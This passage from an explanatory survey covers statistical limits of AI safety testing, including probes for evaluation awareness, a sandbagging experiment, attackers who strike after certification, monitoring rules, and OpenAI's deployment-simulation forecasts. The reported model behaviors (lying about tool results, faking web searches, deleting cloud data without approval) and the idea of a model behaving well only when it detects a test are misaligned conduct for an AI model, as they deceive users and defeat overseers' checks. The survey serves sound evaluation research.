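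Suppose a system fails on every prompt of one kind and on no others. Such prompts make up, on average, one in a million test trials but 99% of what users write. The system has a 99.95% chance of completing 520 trials without a failure, but it then fails in 99% of uses after deployment. Kaur uses an example of this type to show that a test without failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the evaluator assumes some link between the test prompts and users' prompts.

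Kaur compared the test prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the test sets don't represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble the prompts of real attackers, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the test sets.

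The bound depends heavily on how the evaluator assumes the test relates to deployment. An evaluator might assume that no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most ten times the rate in the test, and the upper limit after 520 clean trials rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. An evaluator might instead assume that 99% of use matches the test and that anything could happen in the remaining 1%. The limit is then about 1.6%, and most of it comes from the untested 1%, so further testing can't bring it below 1%.

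A Bayesian can assign separate failure rates to the test and to deployment, with a joint prior that connects them. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that the rates are equal and has a uniform prior for the test rate. If the rates are unrelated, the evaluator expects one failure in 100 uses. After the clean test, the predicted probability of failure in deployment is

0.9 × 1/522 + 0.1 × 1/100,

or one in 367. The 90% doesn't change, because the clean record was equally probable whether or not the rates are equal. With more clean trials the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second remains at one in 1,000. That minimum consists entirely of the evaluator's opinion about how the test differs from use, and only evidence from outside the test can change it.

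### Models that detect tests

A model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well only in tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this ability inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the probe they selected correctly identified which was which about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for prompt length alone and 52% for a random probe.

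Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. They suggest that the first set had the lowest rate because its prompts are short and describe realistic situations.

A model can recognize a test and still behave as usual, so detection alone doesn't make a test misleading. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment restored 83% of the lost accuracy, while shifting the model's activations along the probes' directions restored less than 5%. The model's answers could therefore depend heavily on the apparent setting, at least under such instructions,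 but the signal the probes found had little direct effect.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) cites experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which awareness of being evaluated had only limited effects on models' behavior. OpenAI has published its own measurements of test detection.

If a model behaved well whenever it detected a test, only the undetected trials would provide evidence about its failure rate in real use. Suppose it detects 94% of the test prompts and never fails on those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Its failure rate in the test is then 6% of its rate in use. After 520 clean trials, the upper limit on the rate in use is 0.57% ÷ 0.06, or about 10%. If it detects every test prompt, the trials set no upper limit on the rate in use. The 0.57% limit is still valid for prompts that look like tests,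 but users are affected by the rate in use.

A Bayesian can include the suspicion in the prior, but a clean test then strengthens it. Suppose the evaluator who gives even odds to failure rates of one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 adds a 1% suspicion that the model passes every test but fails once in 100 real uses. Such a model was certain to produce a clean record, while the two ordinary failure rates gave that record an average probability of 77.2%, so the clean test raises the suspicion from 1% to 1.3%. After 100,000 clean trials, the suspicion would reach 99.8%, because a model with either ordinary rate would almost certainly have failed at least once.

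That figure is so extreme because the prior doesn't allow for a very safe model. If the evaluator had also given 1% to a failure rate of one in a million, the suspicion after 100,000 clean trials would be about 52%. But a clean test can't reduce the suspicion below its starting value under any prior, because no rival hypothesis makes a clean record more probable. To reduce it, the evaluator needs trials that the model can't distinguish from real use, or other evidence about how the model behaves when it detects a test.

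### Attackers who wait for certification

A system that can't tell testing from deployment may still behave differently in the two if an outside attacker can tell them apart. Singh considers an attacker who can interfere with a system, for example by altering the messages it receives, but waits until an evaluator has certified it. He compares this to the "defeat devices" that made some cars meet emissions limits only during official tests.

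The attacker has the advantage if certification is final and the attacker learns when it happens, still has access afterwards, and until then leaves everything the evaluator can observe exactly as it would be without an attack. The evaluator then sees the same outcomes before certification with or without the attacker, so no test can distinguish the two situations, not even an adaptive or randomized one.

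The average number of extra failures is at least the number of later uses times the increase in the failure rate times the probability that the evaluator certifies an unattacked system. For example, if an attack raises the failure rate from zero to 50% and the evaluator certifies 95% of unattacked systems, 1,000 unmonitored uses will include at least 475 extra failures on average. A stricter test delays the attack but doesn't reduce this number unless it also certifies fewer unattacked systems.

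Singh tested the idea on simulated robots that plan their movements together. The evaluator certified the system after three trials without a violation. The attacker then became active, and 34 of the next 36 scored trials violated the safety distance. The certification test was very weak, since it was designed to exclude only violation rates of 88% or more. In a second experiment, a simulated banking agent continued from each of 48 certified histories with four more tasks, once with an attack and once without. The agent committed 96 violations in 192 tasks with the attack and none in the 191 scored tasks without it.

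A language model given the attacker's role could also infer from imperfect hints whether the evaluation was over. Before each task, it received a hint that was right 80% of the time. On average, it put the probability that certification had already happened at 7% during the evaluation and 74% afterwards. Replacing random hints with informative ones raised the number of observed violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks. This increase is uncertain because some tasks had no valid result. Counting those in the least favorable way reduces the increase to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero.

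Neither the straight rule nor Laplace's rule can anticipate such a change from the test record. A Bayesian can assign a probability to an attacker, but as with test detection, a clean test can't lower it. Evidence from after certification can, and Singh proposes to keep monitoring and to stop the system if failures become too frequent. The monitor calculates

(average likelihood of the outcomes over a range of higher failure rates) ÷ (their likelihood at an acceptable reference rate).

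The ratio's numerator is the Bayesian probability of the record under a uniform prior on rates above the reference. The system stops permanently when the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate never exceeds the reference, the chance that the system ever stops this way is at most 1 in 20.

In runs of 24 banking tasks against an attacker who knew the monitoring rule, average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 with monitoring. Much of the reduction came from the monitored system completing only 12.2 of the 24 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell from 50% to 31%. Monitoring also requires reliable scoring during use and a choice of reference rate, and it comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

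### Zeros with unclear denominators

An evaluator can't model grouped trials or a change in conditions without knowing what the developer counted. Singh audited one safety claim from each of eight developers, published between January 2025 and August 2026, and looked for reports of zero or near-zero results. Three of the eight gave a count. The table adds the ordinary 95% upper limit for each count. This limit treats the listed units as independent.

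| Developer and model | Reported result | What counts as a trial | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One attempt at a single task | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | One challenge, with 30 attempts | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | One challenge, with 5 to 30 attempts | 21% |

The upper limit depends on what counts as a trial. If Anthropic's four challenges are the trials, the upper limit on the chance of solving a new challenge within 30 attempts is 53%. If the 120 attempts are treated as independent trials, the upper limit is 2.5% per attempt. But the attempts were not independent if some challenges are harder than others.

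The claims Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft gave no denominator, and he found no qualifying document from Mistral. He chose documents by a rule that favored early reports of zeros, so the audit doesn't estimate how common the practice is. The same developers may also report denominators elsewhere.

Microsoft claimed a 0% rate of defects related to self-harm for Phi-4-Mini. A figure like this could mean no failures in 50 trials, or two in 520, which also rounds to 0%. Laplace's rule gives a predicted failure probability of 1 in 52 in the first case and 1 in 174 in the second, so the record with two failures supports the more optimistic prediction. A Bayesian could put a prior on the unreported number of trials, but the prediction would then depend mostly on a guess about a number the developer already knows.

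### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks require an AI agent to complete several steps in order, and full successes may be too rare to observe. Evaluators can divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one and test whether it reaches the next. In a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper".

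Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask how many attempts such an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on what happens after a failure.

The calculation uses 97.5% confidence. If the success rate is the same at all four milestones, its upper bound is 8.8%, because at any higher rate 40 failed attempts in a row would have a probability below 2.5%. The rates could also differ, but equal rates are close to the worst case.

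If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. With an 8.8% chance of success on each attempt, the probability of four straight successes is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. In B attempts, a run of four can start in at most B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185.

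If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. The chance of this is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and more than 1% in 11. The same 40 failures therefore support a budget of 169 attempts or only 10, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress in deployment, which the test record doesn't show.

Both budgets also require that the agent's chance of success at each milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. It fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or reaches a milestone in a better position than the one prepared for the test. The agent must also be unable to skip a milestone or take another route.

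A hidden common cause can break the assumption even if the average success rates are right. Suppose that in each new run the agent has an 8.8% chance of finding a method that works for every milestone, and otherwise fails them all. Each milestone test then succeeds 8.8% of the time, as before. But in deployment, an agent that passes the first milestone passes them all, so its chance of completing the task in four attempts is 8.8% rather than 1 in 16,600.

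A Bayesian has to choose among the same possibilities. The three models below all use uniform priors and the same 40 failures to predict the chance that an agent passes all four milestones in its first four attempts.

| Assumption about the milestones | Chance of success in four attempts |
|---|---|
| One unknown rate applies to all four | 1 in 149,000 |
| Each has its own unrelated rate | 1 in 20,736 |
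| One hidden cause decides all four in each run | 1 in 42 |

If the milestones have unrelated success rates, Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance of passing each one after ten failures, so the chance of passing all four is 1/12⁴, or one in 20,736. If success depends on a hidden cause, the 40 tests are 40 trials of whether the agent finds a working method, and Laplace's rule gives 1/42. An evaluator can't tell which model is right from forty failures in separately prepared tests. Letting an agent that passes one milestone continue to the next could reveal more, since a hidden cause would make the second success much more likely, but this test requires the agent to succeed at least once first.

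## Forecasts from sampled deployment traffic, checked after release

Evaluators can take test prompts from real use rather than write their own, which may not resemble it. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for 20 types of failure in ChatGPT, then measured how often each type occurred after release. Few other evaluators have been able to check predictions based on failure counts against a much larger sample.

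### From old conversations to a forecast

The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Collect recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Delete the last reply in each conversation and have the new model write a replacement.
3. Use automated graders to count the new replies that show each type of failure.
4. Turn each count into a forecast of the failure rate.
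5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare.

The failure types include disallowed content, such as harassment and extremism, and dishonest behavior, such as inventing a tool's results. For step 4, Williams and colleagues apply Jeffreys's rule, (k + ½)/(n + 1), to the simulated replies. If 100 of 200,000 replies fail, the rule gives 50.25 per 100,000, close to the straight rule's 50. If none fail, it gives 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero.

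The forecasts covered the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Those for the first two were retrospective. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were registered publicly, along with the scoring method, and compared with about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

### The log score

To compare forecasting methods, Williams and colleagues use the *log score*. If a forecast is p, and K of N replies fail after release, the score is

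−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

and lower scores are better. If p were the known failure rate, the exact record of those N replies would have probability pᴷ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴷ. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the forecast that made the observed record most probable gets the best score. Scoring the count instead of the exact sequence would add the same constant to every forecast's score, and wouldn't change their order.

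The straight rule can't be used with this score. Suppose three evaluators each make a forecast from 520 clean trials and then observe another 520 outputs.

| Rule | Forecast | Score if no output fails | Score if one output fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 1,042 | 0.50 | 7.45 |
| Laplace | 1 in 522 | 1.00 | 7.25 |

When a sample contains no failures, the straight rule forecasts a failure probability of zero. Its score is perfect until the first failure, then becomes infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. One such score would make the average over all 20 types infinite, however good the other 19 forecasts were. This could easily have happened in OpenAI's data, because one of its older test sets contained no extremism failures for any of the three earlier models.

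Reporting the true rate gives the best log score on average. But the penalty for underestimating a rate by half is about ten times as large at 100 per 100,000 as at 10 per 100,000, so the average over 20 types mostly reflects the most common ones. The score also treats each forecast as a fixed rate and doesn't account for how uncertain the forecaster was.

### How accurate the forecasts were

On a logarithmic scale, the 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates measured after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

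A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published simulation and production rates have a correlation of 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast instead gives 0.87, also with a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The table shows six of the 20 types, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure type | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
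|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This behavior also roughly tripled, but the simulation had predicted a large fall, and its forecast was 21 times too low.

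Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would get a better average log score than repeating the previous model's rates. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 types, but slightly worse on average. They tested the difference by considering all 2²⁰ ways of swapping the two methods' scores within types. About 66% of these combinations were at least as favorable to the simulation as the real result (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the hypothesis. The average also depends heavily on single types. Excluding fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

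The simulation looks better on failures whose rates changed a lot. Williams and colleagues compared 27 changes in disallowed content between successive models. The simulation predicted the right direction for 20 of them, including 12 of the 13 in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts got 16 of the 27 and 7 of the 13 right. OpenAI also reports that the simulation estimates rates better than the baselines do when changes are this large. But such changes can be identified only after release, and selecting them favors the simulation over reusing the previous model's rates, which must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in these cases.

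Developers most need warning of large changes in failure rates, and a forecast that repeats the old rates can never give it. A developer could reasonably use the simulation to decide which failures to investigate, but be more cautious about its exact rates.

### Changes to the registered forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. On April 20, they replaced them with forecasts made after the release, using a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so those results couldn't have influenced the new forecasts.

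The April version had a better average score than the previous model's rates, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.20). The team then found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous rates look like poor predictors of GPT-5.4's. Correcting this one number turned the simulation's small advantage into a small disadvantage.

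A second registered comparison tested the simulation against a baseline derived from failure rates on the difficult prompts. Those rates are far higher than in ordinary use, so Williams and colleagues converted them with a separate formula for each failure type. Each formula had two adjustable numbers and was fitted to data from only three earlier models, which made the baseline fairly weak. The simulation had a better average score than the converted rates (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected the baseline after seeing the production results and doesn't treat this as confirmation.

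More realism didn't improve every forecast. Before the release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. That estimate was closer to the production rate of 63.4 than the later April forecast of 36.5 was. GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0 was closer still.

### Where the errors came from

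The error for calculator hacking is too large to be due to chance. At the production rate, 100,000 simulated replies would contain about 35 cases, not one or two. Either the simulated conditions differed from real use, or users' conversations had changed.

Williams and colleagues separated these causes by simulating a model already in use on its own conversations. Because the conversations match, any remaining difference comes from the simulated environment. The environment was the main source of error, especially for the worst forecasts. The team suspects the problem was mostly technical, because the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. About seven weeks after the team first registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes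 significantly biased.

Changes in the conversations matter too. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's data, could still get a rough estimate from public conversations. Rates typically varied more during one model's period of use than from one model to the next, which helps explain why the previous rates were so hard to improve on.

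Realistic tests are harder to run when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. To check how realistic the simulation is, it gives a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and has it pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the simulating model got access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

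### Whether the model could recognize the simulation

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. To see whether GPT-5.2 could tell the difference, Williams and colleagues gave it complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests often had obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

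OpenAI reports that the figure was 5.1% for simulated conversations. This is good evidence that the simulation lacks the obvious cues of conventional tests, though a model might still notice differences that the classifier missed.

Later results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated tasks. The rate was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because that traffic came from several models, OpenAI gives more weight to the results from the judge model, which picked Astra's simulated work as the real one 42.6% of the time.

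The same simulation covered 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, which was 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. If both models were equally likely to receive each flag, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 1,000. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, the reduction was similar, at 57%.

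Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The 95% upper limit on the rate of these flags is therefore about one in 18,100, based on the assumption that the tasks are independent. This limit applies only to flags on simulated internal tasks, so it doesn't cover plans that the monitor fails to recognize.

### Failure types nobody had listed

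The forecasts cover 20 known types of failure, but a new model might fail in other ways. Williams and colleagues therefore made a separate claim, which needs no prior, that no new type of misaligned behavior would occur in GPT-5.4's real use at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

They planned to audit the 700,000 conversations collected after release, and assumed that the audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times. They also assumed that there were at most ten new types, and allowed a 5% chance of missing any common one. Dividing the 5% equally gives each type a 0.5% chance of being missed. The threshold is therefore the rate at which a type has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

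P(0 cases) + P(1 case) + … + P(9 cases) = 0.005.

The solution is 2.86 per 100,000, which means an average of 20 cases in the sample. This is the Clopper–Pearson calculation for nine failures, at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, as the team had predicted.

The maximum of ten types hardly affects the threshold. Allowing 100 types would raise it only to 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption about the audit matters far more. If the audit reliably found only types that appear at least 100 times, the threshold would be about 18 per 100,000.

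There is little evidence about how well the audit meets this assumption. In a retrospective check, an audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release, but that was only one behavior, and a relatively common one. OpenAI ran a harder check on its monitor for coding agents by removing the description of each known category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. Of the cases it had originally rated 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half still got a 3. Human reviewers mainly look at cases rated 3 or 4, so a new type of failure could appear more than ten times without anyone recognizing it.

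The threshold also applies to each type of failure separately, so ten new types that each occurred slightly less often than 2.86 per 100,000 could add up to almost 29 failures per 100,000 without contradicting the claim.

### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. If it contains none, Jeffreys's rule forecasts one failure in 2 million conversations, which is five times the true rate. The forecast would be the same if the model could never fail in this way.

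## Estimates that use more than pass and fail counts

Counting failures in n trials can't measure a rate far below 1/n, even when the trials come from real conversations. But the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible tokens can show how close it came to a harmful output in a trial that ended safely. Several recent methods use these probabilities to estimate rates too low to measure by counting, and each relies on some assumption in place of observed failures.

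### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of producing the harmful output its *elicitation probability*, p. A pass-or-fail test scores two refusals the same, even if p is 1 in 50 for one query and 1 in a billion for the other. When the harmful output is a fixed sentence, an evaluator can calculate p exactly by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens, even if the model never writes the sentence during testing.

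The forecast has five steps:

1. Calculate p for every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the second highest.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
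5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The result is a forecast of p, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. On such a line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of what it was, and the forecast is based on the assumption that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase.

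| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1 in 31,600 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·³⁷⁵, or 1 in 2,370 | forecast |
| 1 million | 10⁻²·⁵³, or 1 in 340 | forecast |

A line through ln p itself would have given a probability of 10⁻² at 100,000 queries, 1 at a million, and more than 1 beyond that. Taking the second logarithm keeps the extrapolated probability from exceeding 1.

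The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of only three families of distributions, much as sums of many random values tend toward the bell curve. If that family is the Gumbel, the share of values above a high threshold x is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), where μ and β are constants, and the logarithm of that expression is a straight line in x. The theory doesn't determine which family applies to a given model. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, since drawing more queries is a little like optimizing for longer. This analogy makes the straight line worth trying but doesn't prove that it holds.

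They tested it on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A rival forecast that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast.

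Many of these probabilities were too small to matter in practice, because most of the tests measured the probability of a single fixed sentence and ignored other ways of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, in which they sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses to each query at least 100 times and looked for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, and the forecast correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

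The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times as large as the tests, and the queries for both came from the same source. In place of observed failures, the forecast relies on the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the data and that deployment brings no new kinds of query. It can be read in frequency terms as an estimate of the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues put no prior on the forecast and give no margin of error.

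### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that step 3 is one source of the errors and usually makes the forecast too high. The method plots the highest of 1,000 scores as one in 1,001, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest score is as rare as one in 1,782. The tenth highest is about one in 105, close to its plotted position of one in 100. The method therefore treats the highest scores as more common than they are, and its forecast rises too fast.

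The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The most dangerous error is missing a rare group of high-risk queries in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum constructed an example in which a model holds a secret password and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimized attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

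*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which presents the same analysis, calls over-prediction "the safety-favorable direction" in its abstract, but a developer can't count on forecasts erring that way. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

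No forecaster can learn about a rare group from ordinary queries if the model's behavior on the two is unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that the line predicts its worst cases. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become predictable by becoming worse. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs deployment-sized sets of prompts that include the rare group, so it helps more with new examples of known attacks than with attacks nobody has thought of.

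### Importance sampling

Another approach is to make failures common, count them, and correct for having done so. In *importance sampling*, the evaluator draws outputs from an altered, less safe model. If P(x) is the probability that the tested model writes output x, and A(x) is the probability that the altered model does, the estimate from n outputs is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/A(xᵢ),

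where h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts for less than one if the alteration made it more likely.

Suppose the only harmful output has probability 0.0001 under the tested model and 0.2 under the altered one. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 520 outputs from the altered model, the evaluator expects 104 failures, which gives an estimate of 104 × 0.0005 ÷ 520 = 0.0001. The estimate's typical error is about 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.3 million outputs to match that error.

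If there is also a second harmful output, with probability 0.0009 under the tested model but only 0.0001 under the altered one, the true failure rate is 0.001. The second output has a 95% chance of never appearing in 520 samples. The estimate then stays near 0.0001, which is ten times too low, and appears just as precise as before. If the second output appears once, its weight is 9, and the estimate jumps to 0.0174, which is 17 times too high. Over many runs the estimates average to the true rate, but almost every one is badly wrong.

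Importance sampling assumes that the altered model produces every important form of the failure often enough to appear in the sample. A tiny probability for each form is sufficient in principle, but not with only a few hundred samples.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the altered model by *activation steering*. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the activations while the model generates text. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' next-token probabilities or use the steered model for only the first few tokens. They choose the settings with a pilot run on 10% of the queries.

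Direct sampling had already shown that single answers are a poor guide. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts when it answered each once using its most likely tokens, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts. Importance sampling matched the rates from those 10,000 attempts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that paraphrasing one question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

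The comparison can't confirm the lowest estimates. Angell and colleagues report one probability of 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to check with 10,000 direct samples. They also excluded from the comparison any query for which direct sampling found no failure.

They then used their estimates in place of the fixed-sentence probabilities to predict the worst case among new prompts, and the predictions were close. But they had randomly split 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions between the test and the new prompts, so for most of the "new" prompts, the test probably included another paraphrase of the same question. Each of these estimates can be read as a frequency, the share of answers that would be harmful if the same prompt were repeated indefinitely.

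### Sampling failure-prone inputs

The altered distribution can also be over questions instead of answers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Failures clustered strongly: in one problem about colored golf balls, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

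The program first samples versions uniformly, records which values appear in the failures, and makes those values more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it reweights the results with the same formula. It always keeps some uniform sampling so that every version remains possible and the weights stay bounded.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered each question 16 times and the majority answer counted, this method reached a given precision on one problem with 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. With four answers per question, the reduction on the same problem was about 1.1-fold, because more of the errors were random slips. Most reductions were between one- and fivefold.

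The method assumes that failures cluster around particular values and that the first rounds find some of them. Without any failures to learn from, the program keeps sampling as before. For model–problem pairs with no failures in a million trials, Kim and colleagues report an ordinary 99% binomial interval with an upper end of one in 189,000. Counting alone establishes five-nines reliability for these pairs, without reweighting. Elsewhere they report 99% confidence intervals with the usual frequency meaning, and they checked that these intervals contained the reference rate about as often as they should.

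### Copying promising partial outputs

Some of these problems disappear if the tested model generates every token. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), the model writes many outputs in parallel and pauses at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the program groups the unfinished outputs, copies those in sparse groups and discards some from crowded ones, then adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

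Suppose 1,000 unfinished outputs each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look as if they might turn harmful. Those ten have a total weight of 0.01. The program replaces them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and keeps 500 of the others. If three of the copies and none of the others end up harmful, the estimate is 0.00006. Direct sampling of 1,000 outputs can't give any estimate between zero and 0.001.

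Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups. This frequency guarantee holds over repeated runs and requires no assumption about the form of the failures. The result of a single run is useful only if the grouping separates promising outputs from hopeless ones. The best version used the model's internal activations early on and a harmfulness score later.

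They tested it on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text in about one of every 80,000 stories, using 14,336 samples per run. Direct sampling would give an estimate of zero in about 84% of such runs. Random grouping gave zero in 91% of runs, and the best grouping did so in about 3%, compared with 11% for the method of Angell and colleagues.

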